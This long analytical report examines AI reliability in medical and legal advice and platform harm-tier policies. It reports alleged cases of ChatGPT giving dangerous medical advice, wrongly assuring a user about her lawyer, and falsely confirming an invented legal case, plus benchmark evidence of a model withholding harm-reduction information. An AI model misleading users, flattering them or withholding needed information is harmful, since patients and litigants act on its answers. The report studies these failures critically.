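In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's advice. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK scenarios that described an illness in everyday terms. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to trusted websites, most often the National Health Service's.

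| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Language models playing the patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

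The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but did so only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The transcripts indicate that this was partly because people did not tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information that a doctor would have asked for, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later.

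Accuracy fell further between the conversation and the participant's decision. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, and were right only slightly more often than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in much the same way, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

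The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and today's models are much better. They may also ask better questions, but higher test scores would not prove that, because scores in the study hardly predicted how well people did. Some models scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right. Language models playing patients were also a poor substitute for human participants, because they did better and their results barely predicted the human results.

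Checking the chatbot's claims would have solved only part of this problem. A user can pick the wrong condition from a chatbot's list even when every condition on it is a reasonable possibility. Checking claims also can't reveal a symptom the user never mentioned. A medical check therefore has to cover whether the chatbot asked the important questions and whether the user can tell which advice matters most.

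### Health answers in Google's search summaries

In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that a Google AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". Many of these patients struggle to keep their weight up and need the calories. KFF's *Abortion Pill Safety Decisions by FDA Were Science-Based, New JAMA Study Finds*, a round-up of health news, mentions another overview that described the pap smear, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

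The newspaper also found misleading answers about liver blood tests. Normal ranges depend on factors such as age and sex, so a list of numbers without that context can reassure someone who is seriously ill. The answers may have misled partly by omission, because each number could be right for some patients.

After the investigation, Google removed some of the summaries, specifically those for certain searches about the normal range for liver tests (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). A Google spokesperson would not comment on individual removals but said the company acts when overviews lack context or break its policies. Slightly reworded searches could still produce an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

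Removing AI answers to some questions is a crude kind of harm tier. Users lose little on a search page because the ordinary links remain, whereas a chatbot's refusal may leave them with nothing. But Google withdrew answers for particular searches instead of correcting a claim wherever it appeared, and only after journalists had found the errors. A better tier would cover every question about interpreting a liver test, however it is phrased. It might also keep the overview but add a note that the laboratory's own range and the patient's circumstances matter.

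### The Florida pastor's lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The following account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a nervous system disorder, and wrote him a recovery plan. It also alleges that in mid-2025 ChatGPT advised him to stay in his recliner and move little, and said his dizzy spells would be serious only after another eight to ten episodes.

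On 13 July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors said immobility had probably caused it. He says that hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and that it replied this was "not something dangerous".

If the account is accurate, ChatGPT made a harmful recommendation by advising the pastor to keep still and a harmful omission by not sending him to a doctor. A system that checked general medical facts could have missed both, because the danger depended on his symptoms and his weeks of sitting still. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care.

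Walters's claim failed because he had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. To avoid that problem, Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI broke California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. Under state law, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence, and OpenAI would then have to show that it took due care. It is an open question whether a chatbot practises medicine when it answers a user. The complaint also cites a statute that bars AI systems from implying they hold a medical licence, but that law took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism.

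Nobody has reported a ruling in the case. Winters also asked the court to order safeguards, but OpenAI launched its new health feature anyway (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it*, 2026). At least two other families have sued OpenAI this year. One alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom to a student who then died of an overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). The other alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

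### Where US regulators draw the line

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It does not regulate general health information, and it leaves alone most low-risk wellness products, such as apps that encourage exercise. Congress has also exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, if a doctor can review the basis for each recommendation. That exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

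On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both decision-support software and wellness products. The FDA commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI. It adds that the agency had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Specialists disagree about how much has changed. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* sees an intention to relax the rules, while Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) finds mostly tighter definitions and new examples.

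Two features of the guidance resemble harm tiers. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software is more likely to count as a device if it is for urgent decisions or if its marketing or functions refer to a disease. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support* warns that the FDA is also more likely to call a product a device the less a doctor can see of how it works.

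The boundary still depends heavily on what a product is for, and a general-purpose chatbot can be for almost anything. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for diagnosis or treatment, yet it introduced ChatGPT Health partly to recommend how urgently people should see a clinician, which resembles triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such products may need safety tests before release, as medical devices do. The FDA is preparing a new framework for AI, according to Nixon Peabody's *For 2026 FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026), and may eventually address the question there.

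Letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation is a sensible defence against bad advice, but it doesn't help much when the AI leaves out advice it should have given, because there is no recommendation to review.

### Whether more caution makes medical answers safer

Suppose 1,000 medical answers contain 100 severe errors, of which 80 are omissions and 20 are harmful recommendations, roughly the split in NOHARM. A check that catches 90% of the harmful recommendations prevents 18 errors. If it also wrongly deletes essential advice from 2% of the answers, it adds 20 errors, bringing the total to 102. A medical tier that checks only whether statements are true can therefore leave patients slightly worse off, even if it catches most of the false ones.

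Caution may not have caused the omissions. A model may leave out a blood test because it failed to identify the need for one, or because it was keeping its answer short. When Wu and colleagues asked general-purpose models for complete answers, the models' scores improved. The same instruction made the specialised clinical tools worse, perhaps because their developers had already tuned them for the task.

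*IatroBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the harm caused by caution. It rates the harm from missing information on a scale of 0 to 4, and some of its scenarios involve harm reduction, which usually means helping people who will take a risk anyway to take it more safely. On three of these, GPT-5.2 scored 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0, while Claude Opus scored 0, 0 and 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0 or 1 on most of the emergency scenarios, so it did not lack medical competence in general. This pattern is consistent with a model withholding information on sensitive subjects, though the scores alone can't prove that this is the cause.

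Caution can also mean sending more people to a doctor, which adds information instead of removing it. This would have helped Winters, if his account is right. Some appointments would be wasted, but a missed embolism is so much worse that many wasted appointments are tolerable.

Checking for completeness is harder than checking for truth because the checker has to know what the answer should include. In NOHARM, three physicians rated every possible action in each case, which no company could arrange for every question. A second model can do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's answer could reduce errors if the final reviewer was strong, and that a reviewer from a different company beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points. A medical tier could also limit its completeness check to the most serious omissions, such as failing to mention a dangerous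 drug interaction or a symptom that needs emergency care.

The case against holding answers back is strongest for people who can't see a doctor. For them the alternative may be nothing, the option that did worst in NOHARM. However, the evidence that AI helps physicians is better than the evidence that it helps patients. Bean's participants did no better with AI than with their usual sources, and all of them lived in a country with a free health service and a good public website. People without either might benefit more, but the study can't show that. They are also less likely to have test results to give the chatbot, and ChatGPT Health was 78% accurate with such results and 55% accurate without them.

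Lack of access to care can both lower and raise the confidence threshold. In the earlier example, counting damage of 4 from getting no answer lowered the threshold from 90% to 50%. But someone without a doctor also has nobody to catch a mistake. If that increases the damage from a wrong answer from 9 to 19, the threshold goes back up to 75%. An assistant could often do better by asking whether the person can reach a clinic, a pharmacist or a nurse's phone line, and then giving advice that fits.

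## Legal claims: invented citations and the duty to check them

A legal citation is much easier to check than medical advice, because a search of the public record usually shows within minutes whether a court decided the case. Lawyers also have a professional duty to check, yet invented cases keep turning up in court papers. This makes the law a good test of rules that depend on users to check AI output.

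### How an invented case reaches a court

The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyer, who had only a limited research subscription, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help him oppose dismissal. ChatGPT invented several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations. Citations follow a strict format of party names, volume, page, court and year, so a model can easily write a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist.

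The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the reply was yes. A colleague who had not done the research signed the brief. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases. When the judge demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers sent him opinions that ChatGPT had also generated. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material, records a $5,000 penalty for the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge punished them largely for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

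People can now pass on a case invented by AI without opening a chatbot. In late 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited one to the High Court in London. It came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary web search, according to a Guardian article quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### How common the problem is

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. They come from dozens of countries, but most are from the United States, where court records are easiest to search. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed Charlotin's database on 12 October, when 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American cases, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 14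 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Journalists found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales this year, not all of them involving citations (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible.

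The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better models and tools. But he often finds cases late, so the latest counts will probably grow and the decline may be smaller than it looks. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (January 2026) reported 719 cases in the database, but by November the database held about 944 from before 2026.

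The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only suspected. For 321 of the 587 entries about US lawyers, the AI tool is listed only as "Implied". Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. That is plausible, because Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, which must amount to far more filings than the database contains.

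### What a signature promises

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it, including people who represent themselves. By signing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments are based on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. The rule doesn't forbid using ChatGPT, but relying on ChatGPT's output to establish that a case exists is not a reasonable inquiry.

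This duty applies regardless of how the error arose. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court considered the case of a lawyer who admitted that two cases cited in her brief did not exist but denied that AI had written the passage. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the citations came from. The court still removed them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

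The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, gave more detailed advice in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion doesn't bind courts, but state regulators follow the association's guidance closely. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the AI tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for instance, may not have to reread every contract it summarises. Using AI to generate ideas may require even less checking.

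The opinion's tiers depend more on how likely an error is than on how much damage it would do. In the checking rule (1 − p) × d × H > k, the tiers mostly differ in p. Court filings are an exception, because lawyers must review the analysis and citations in everything they file, whatever tool they used.

The opinion's suggestion that tools designed for lawyers may need less checking looks too generous. In April 2026, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted that errors had come from one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel. The federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

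Courts disagree about whether AI needs rules of its own. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI but decided against it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a new state rule that requires verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". The state rule seems more useful than a certificate about AI because it also covers errors from search summaries, colleagues and old templates.

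The leading English judgment, *Ayinde* (2025), concerned two cases. In one, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it. The judges added that guidance alone was not enough, and that they expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. The Crown prosecutor's citation came more than a year after this judgment.

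### What courts do to offenders

Penalties vary widely and often depend on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the invented citations. Vaquill's review describes most of the cases below, and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* covers *LeTennier*.

| Case | Penalty | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served | Falsely blamed an intern |
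| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204, the largest in the US data | Deleted fake cases but kept the legal statements they had supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing |
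| *LeTennier* (New York) | $5,000 for the AI errors | Cited many more fake cases after a warning |

A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Most lawyers receive lighter penalties. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than $1 (median $3,000), and 116 record a professional sanction.

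Treating candour as a reason for leniency makes sense because it encourages lawyers to report an invented case before the court relies on it, which limits the harm. But it also gives lawyers less reason to check their citations, since those who skip the check can still apologise and seek a lighter penalty.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

In the newest test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had models write briefs and found errors that are harder to spot than invented cases. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Hicks (2026) describes the test in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* and adds that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support.

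The best-known error rates date from 2024, when Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested specialist legal research tools and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool. GPT-4, with no legal database to search, hallucinated in 43%. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it, so many of the errors involved real cases. People sometimes misread the figures as the share of citations that the tools invented. The products have changed greatly since 2024, so the figures shouldn't be used to describe current ones.

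Legal tech vendors' claims about the accuracy of their AI tools have not been reliable. Charlotin compared the vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

Even a low error rate matters in a document with many citations. If each citation is 99% likely to be real, and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.99²⁰). The lawyer in *LeTennier* argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. At that rate, 88% of 20-citation briefs would contain at least one fake.

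### Why lawyers still don't check

Ignorance of the risk explains less of the problem of invented citations each year. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026) describes how lawyers for an American anti-pornography group replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that had more of them.

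One cause is that the person who signs often did not do the research. In *Mata* the signer relied on a colleague, and in *Ayinde* a solicitor relied on his client. Each may assume somebody else has opened the cases.

Money also discourages lawyers from reading the cases they cite. Suppose that reading them properly takes two hours, for which a lawyer could bill $600, and that skipping this creates a 5% chance of a serious error reaching the court. If the court punishes half of these errors, a $3,000 fine costs the lawyer $75 on average. The total penalty, including damage to the lawyer's career, would have to exceed $24,000 before reading the cases paid for itself. Confirming only that the cases exist might take 20 minutes, or $100 of time, and at the same odds would pay for itself once the penalty exceeded $4,000. Lawyers who think only of penalties therefore have much more reason to look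 for invented cases than for misdescribed ones.

This calculation leaves out the harm to the client and the opponent, which a duty to check is meant to make the signer consider. The duty works poorly when penalties are small or uncertain. But the law has an advantage over medicine and defamation because a trained opponent has a strong incentive to check the same document, as happened in *Mata*, where the opponent caught the error. Someone reading ChatGPT's advice at home has no trained opponent to check it.

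The duty to check citations is least realistic for people without lawyers. They may not know that AI can invent citations, and they may struggle to understand a real decision when they find one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), is not surprised that they depend on free or cheap AI tools, since most Americans can't afford a lawyer. Fines will teach some of them to check citations without giving them the skill to read case law.

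### When the judge makes the mistake

An invented case does the most damage when a judge relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a woman's divorce in an order that cited two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The woman had to appeal before the state's appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

Court staff using AI have also introduced errors into rulings. Two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers noticed serious mistakes. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the other. Neither ruling had gone through the judge's usual review.

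A ruling takes effect at once and other courts may cite it, so it deserves stricter checking than a brief. Yet no opposing party can check it before the judge issues it. Courts could give the parties a draft list of the authorities that neither side had cited, though this would slow down urgent cases. They could also run an automatic search for every citation, which would take seconds.

### What an automatic search would catch

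Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a lookup service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Hicks, writing for the organisation, sets out what each kind of error requires:

- A lookup exposes a case that doesn't exist.
- Somebody has to read a real case to see whether it supports the point.
- A citator, a service that tracks later decisions, shows whether a court has overturned it.
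- A lawyer who knows the client has to spot a harmful concession or a missing argument.

Like the five-cent search in the earlier table, looking up a citation is almost always worthwhile, because the first few minutes an opposing lawyer spends looking for a fake case cost far more than the lookup.

Developers could run the search before showing an answer, which would protect people who don't know they should check. Courts could run it when they receive a filing, but they should flag missing cases rather than reject the filing automatically, because no collection is complete. Suppose 1,000 citations include 10 fakes, and the search flags all 10 along with 20 real cases that its collection lacks. Someone would then have to look for 30 cases instead of 1,000. Automatic rejection would penalise twice as many real citations as fake ones.

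A lookup would probably remove most wholly invented cases, but it would not catch errors about real ones. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. A search for the case names would have caught the ten fabricated cases. It might also reassure readers about the rest, since a misdescribed case passes the search and looks verified. When a lookup finds a case, the result should state that the case exists and that nobody has yet checked its contents.

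Shay Elbaum has proposed requiring everyone to attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would help the judge check what a case says. However, the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies of invented cases, so the court would still have to compare the copies with an official source.

### The lawsuit over ChatGPT's legal advice

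Checking citations cannot stop someone from bringing a hopeless case. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence, interfered with a contract and helped a user to abuse the legal process (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, 2026).

According to Nippon, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. She gave his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it answered that he had. She dismissed him and used ChatGPT to challenge the settlement. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, 21 motions followed in that case, and then a new lawsuit. One filing cited an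 invented case. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss Nippon's suit, arguing that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that improves access to justice, and says the tool cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the tool and is responsible for it. The case was still pending in October.

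A tool can be useful without intending anything, which answers Kalish's accusation that OpenAI is being inconsistent. OpenAI's argument is strong against the claims that require intent but weaker against the licensing claim. The licensing claim has its own problems, because Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals instead of the 1917 law that bars corporations from giving legal services. States also define the practice of law differently. South Carolina's highest court decided in 2014 that LegalZoom, a website that helps customers complete legal forms, was not practising law, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). ChatGPT does more than LegalZoom did in that case when it writes a user's legal arguments.

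Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as a failure of design, because OpenAI built no firm barrier between legal information and legal advice. A fact-checker would miss that flaw, but a barrier would block good advice along with bad. Licensing law has the same defect, since it depends on who gives the advice and not on whether the advice is right. Either could keep someone facing eviction without a lawyer from getting a correct explanation of the deadline for responding. Dela Torre did have a lawyer, and if Nippon's account is accurate, ChatGPT could have helped her most by telling her that her lawyer was probably right about the release.

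## How platforms and publishers sort content by potential harm

Licensing law regulates who gives advice, but platforms and publishers handle far more material than any licensing board could, so they judge the content itself or how it was made. YouTube has sorted AI videos by subject and then by realism. Google's search raters consider the effect on readers, Meta considers the risk of deceiving the public, Wikipedia gives special protection to living people, and newsrooms consider what they use AI for. Unlike AI developers' usage policies and the EU AI Act, these rules mainly govern what people publish. Some require evidence for a risky claim, some require human review, and others require only a label.

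### YouTube: from subject to realism

In March 2024 YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content, meaning anything a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* described two tiers of labels. Most of these videos got a label in the expanded description, which viewers see only if they open it. Videos on sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections or finance also got a more prominent label on the video itself. An older YouTube help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, also listed armed conflicts and natural disasters, and explained that information on such subjects can greatly affect people's well-being, finances or safety.

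On 27 May 2026 YouTube replaced the two tiers with one label format for all photorealistic content that creators generate or meaningfully alter with AI. The label now appears directly below the player, or over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Animated or slightly altered content gets a notice in the expanded description. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* doesn't mention the old list of subjects, but the newer help page no longer includes it, so a realistic fake of a beach now gets the same label as a realistic fake of a hospital.

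One advantage of the change is that software can look for signs of AI in the picture, whereas people can disagree about whether a video on dieting is about health. YouTube began checking for these signs in the same month, and now adds a label when it detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared. Creators can usually reverse a mistaken label. But viewers no longer get a signal that an error on the video's subject could hurt them.

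Under either version of its disclosure rule, YouTube did not check whether a video was true, and a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings. Both versions exempt scripts written with AI, so a creator can read a chatbot's invented accusation aloud on camera without disclosing that AI wrote it. The newer help page, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, does require a label on realistic AI footage that makes it look as if a real person has been arrested or gave advice they never gave.

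### Google: the effect on the reader

Google, which owns YouTube, pays people to grade samples of its search results. Their manual holds pages it calls "Your Money or Your Life" to a stricter standard. Google used to define this category by a list of topics, including news, finance, shopping and health. In 2022 it redefined the category around the harm that content could do to individuals or society, as Search Engine Land (2022) reported. YouTube adopted its own list of topics two years later.

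Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), dated 11 September, keeps the harm-based approach. A topic qualifies if bad information about it could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, or society at large. Raters consider whether a careful person would consult an expert and whether even a small error could do harm. Heart attack symptoms qualify, for instance, but a ranking of film soundtracks doesn't. The 2025 edition explicitly names elections and voting and, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), adds examples of how to rate AI Overviews.

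Google's raters review only a sample of pages, and only after publication. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content* notes that an individual rating doesn't directly change a page's ranking. The ratings help Google judge whether its systems work. Raters can't remove a dangerous falsehood they find, and publishers don't have to supply evidence before a page appears.

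Sorting by harm is more flexible than sorting by subject. A rater can recognise that a page about mixing cleaning products is dangerous even though its subject is housekeeping. The manual also counts harm to people other than the reader, so an accusation against a named person could qualify. But the raters' questions suit advice better than accusations, since few people would consult an expert about a fiddler's biography.

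### Meta: the risk of deceiving the public

Meta uses three labels for manipulated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to review its moderation, gives the fullest account of the criteria in its decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). "AI Info" indicates only that somebody used AI. "High Risk" is for content that shows reliable signs of digital alteration and creates a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public about something important. "High Risk AI" also requires reliable signs that the alteration involved AI.

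Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the two high-risk labels, and only after human review. At the time of the decision, applying either label did not lead Meta to demote the post or stop recommending it, although people who tried to share it might see a pop-up warning.

The Board's case shows that such a tier can achieve little when few posts reach the reviewers. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human review. A separate system sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta's policy team examined the video only after the Board took the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

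The Board ruled on 10 March 2026 that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. It also criticised Meta for relying so heavily on users to disclose their own use of AI, which a page pretending to be a news source is unlikely to do. Some Board members wanted Meta to limit the spread of high-risk posts as well as label them.

Meta replied on 8 May. According to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by the Board's co-chair, Mansour, the company declined to write a separate set of rules for AI content and was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often. European fact-checkers also think the threshold for labelling is too high. Their professional network, EFCSN (2026), commented on a fake video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar and proposed a label whenever content might reasonably mislead a significant part of the public.

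Both thresholds protect the public from diffuse harm. A fake that ruins one private person may meet neither, because it may deceive only a few hundred neighbours about something of no public importance. Meta has a separate rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults, but two cases in 2026 exposed gaps in it.

One case concerned a young woman who had given a news interview about women's health. Someone used AI to turn the interview into a video in which she claimed to hold an official health post and gave dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its imagery rule did not cover "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct". The other case concerned a fake video of a Scottish councillor talking about immigration. Meta left that video up too, because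 it does not extend the imagery rule to adult public figures.

The Board overturned both decisions on 17 September 2026 and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Among other things, it wants Meta to give priority to AI content that users report (Karissa Bell, Engadget, 2026). In the councillor's case, the Board based its decision on hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). That reasoning would not help a councillor shown taking a bribe in a fake video.

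Meta tightened its disclosure rules on 2 December 2026. Realistic AI images, video and audio now need a label, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An earlier Meta help page exempted images. When Meta detects an undisclosed fake, it stops recommending the post until the creator adds a label or wins a review. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole profile or page.

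The new rule gives creators an incentive to disclose, which the Board had found lacking. But the penalty depends on disclosure rather than harm. A harmless AI video of a street market loses its recommendations if the creator forgets the label, while a damaging fake that is labeled can keep them unless it breaks some other rule.

### Wikipedia: who the claim is about

Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, editors must support any contentious statement about a living person with a reliable published source and remove any that lacks one "immediately and without waiting for discussion". The policy covers every page, so an accusation against a chef in an article about a restaurant gets the same treatment as one in the chef's biography. It usually doesn't cover companies, so a business like Wolf River Electric would be left out.

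Wikipedia's standard is stricter still for accusations of crime. If the accused isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving the accusation out until a court convicts the person. If the accused is a public figure, editors need several reliable sources. American defamation law also treats the two groups differently, but Wikipedia requires good evidence in both cases.

The policy generally bars editors from using court records on their own to support claims about living people. An editor or a model can attach a genuine record to the wrong person, which complicates the earlier suggestion that an AI system should need a source such as a court record before it accuses anyone. A news report that gives an age, a town and an occupation makes this mistake less likely, but MacIsaac's case shows that a model can still make it. The best rule for an AI system might require both a reliable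 source and an identifying detail besides the person's name.

Wikipedia has a separate guideline for medical statements, which asks editors to rely on systematic reviews, textbooks and advice from recognised expert bodies, and to avoid single studies and ordinary news reports. This standard can apply to only part of a sentence. For example, a newspaper investigation may be a good source on a doctor's conduct but a poor one on a drug's effect on the liver, even when one sentence mentions both.

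Wikipedia's rules on AI, by contrast, depend on who wrote the text. In August 2025, the English-language edition let administrators quickly delete pages with obvious signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that don't exist or phrases addressed to a chatbot's user. In March 2026, it banned editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to lightly copy-edit their own work or to translate. Otherwise, volunteers would have to spend hours verifying text that takes seconds to produce. The ban doesn't need harm tiers because the sourcing rules already apply to every claim, whether a person or a model wrote it.

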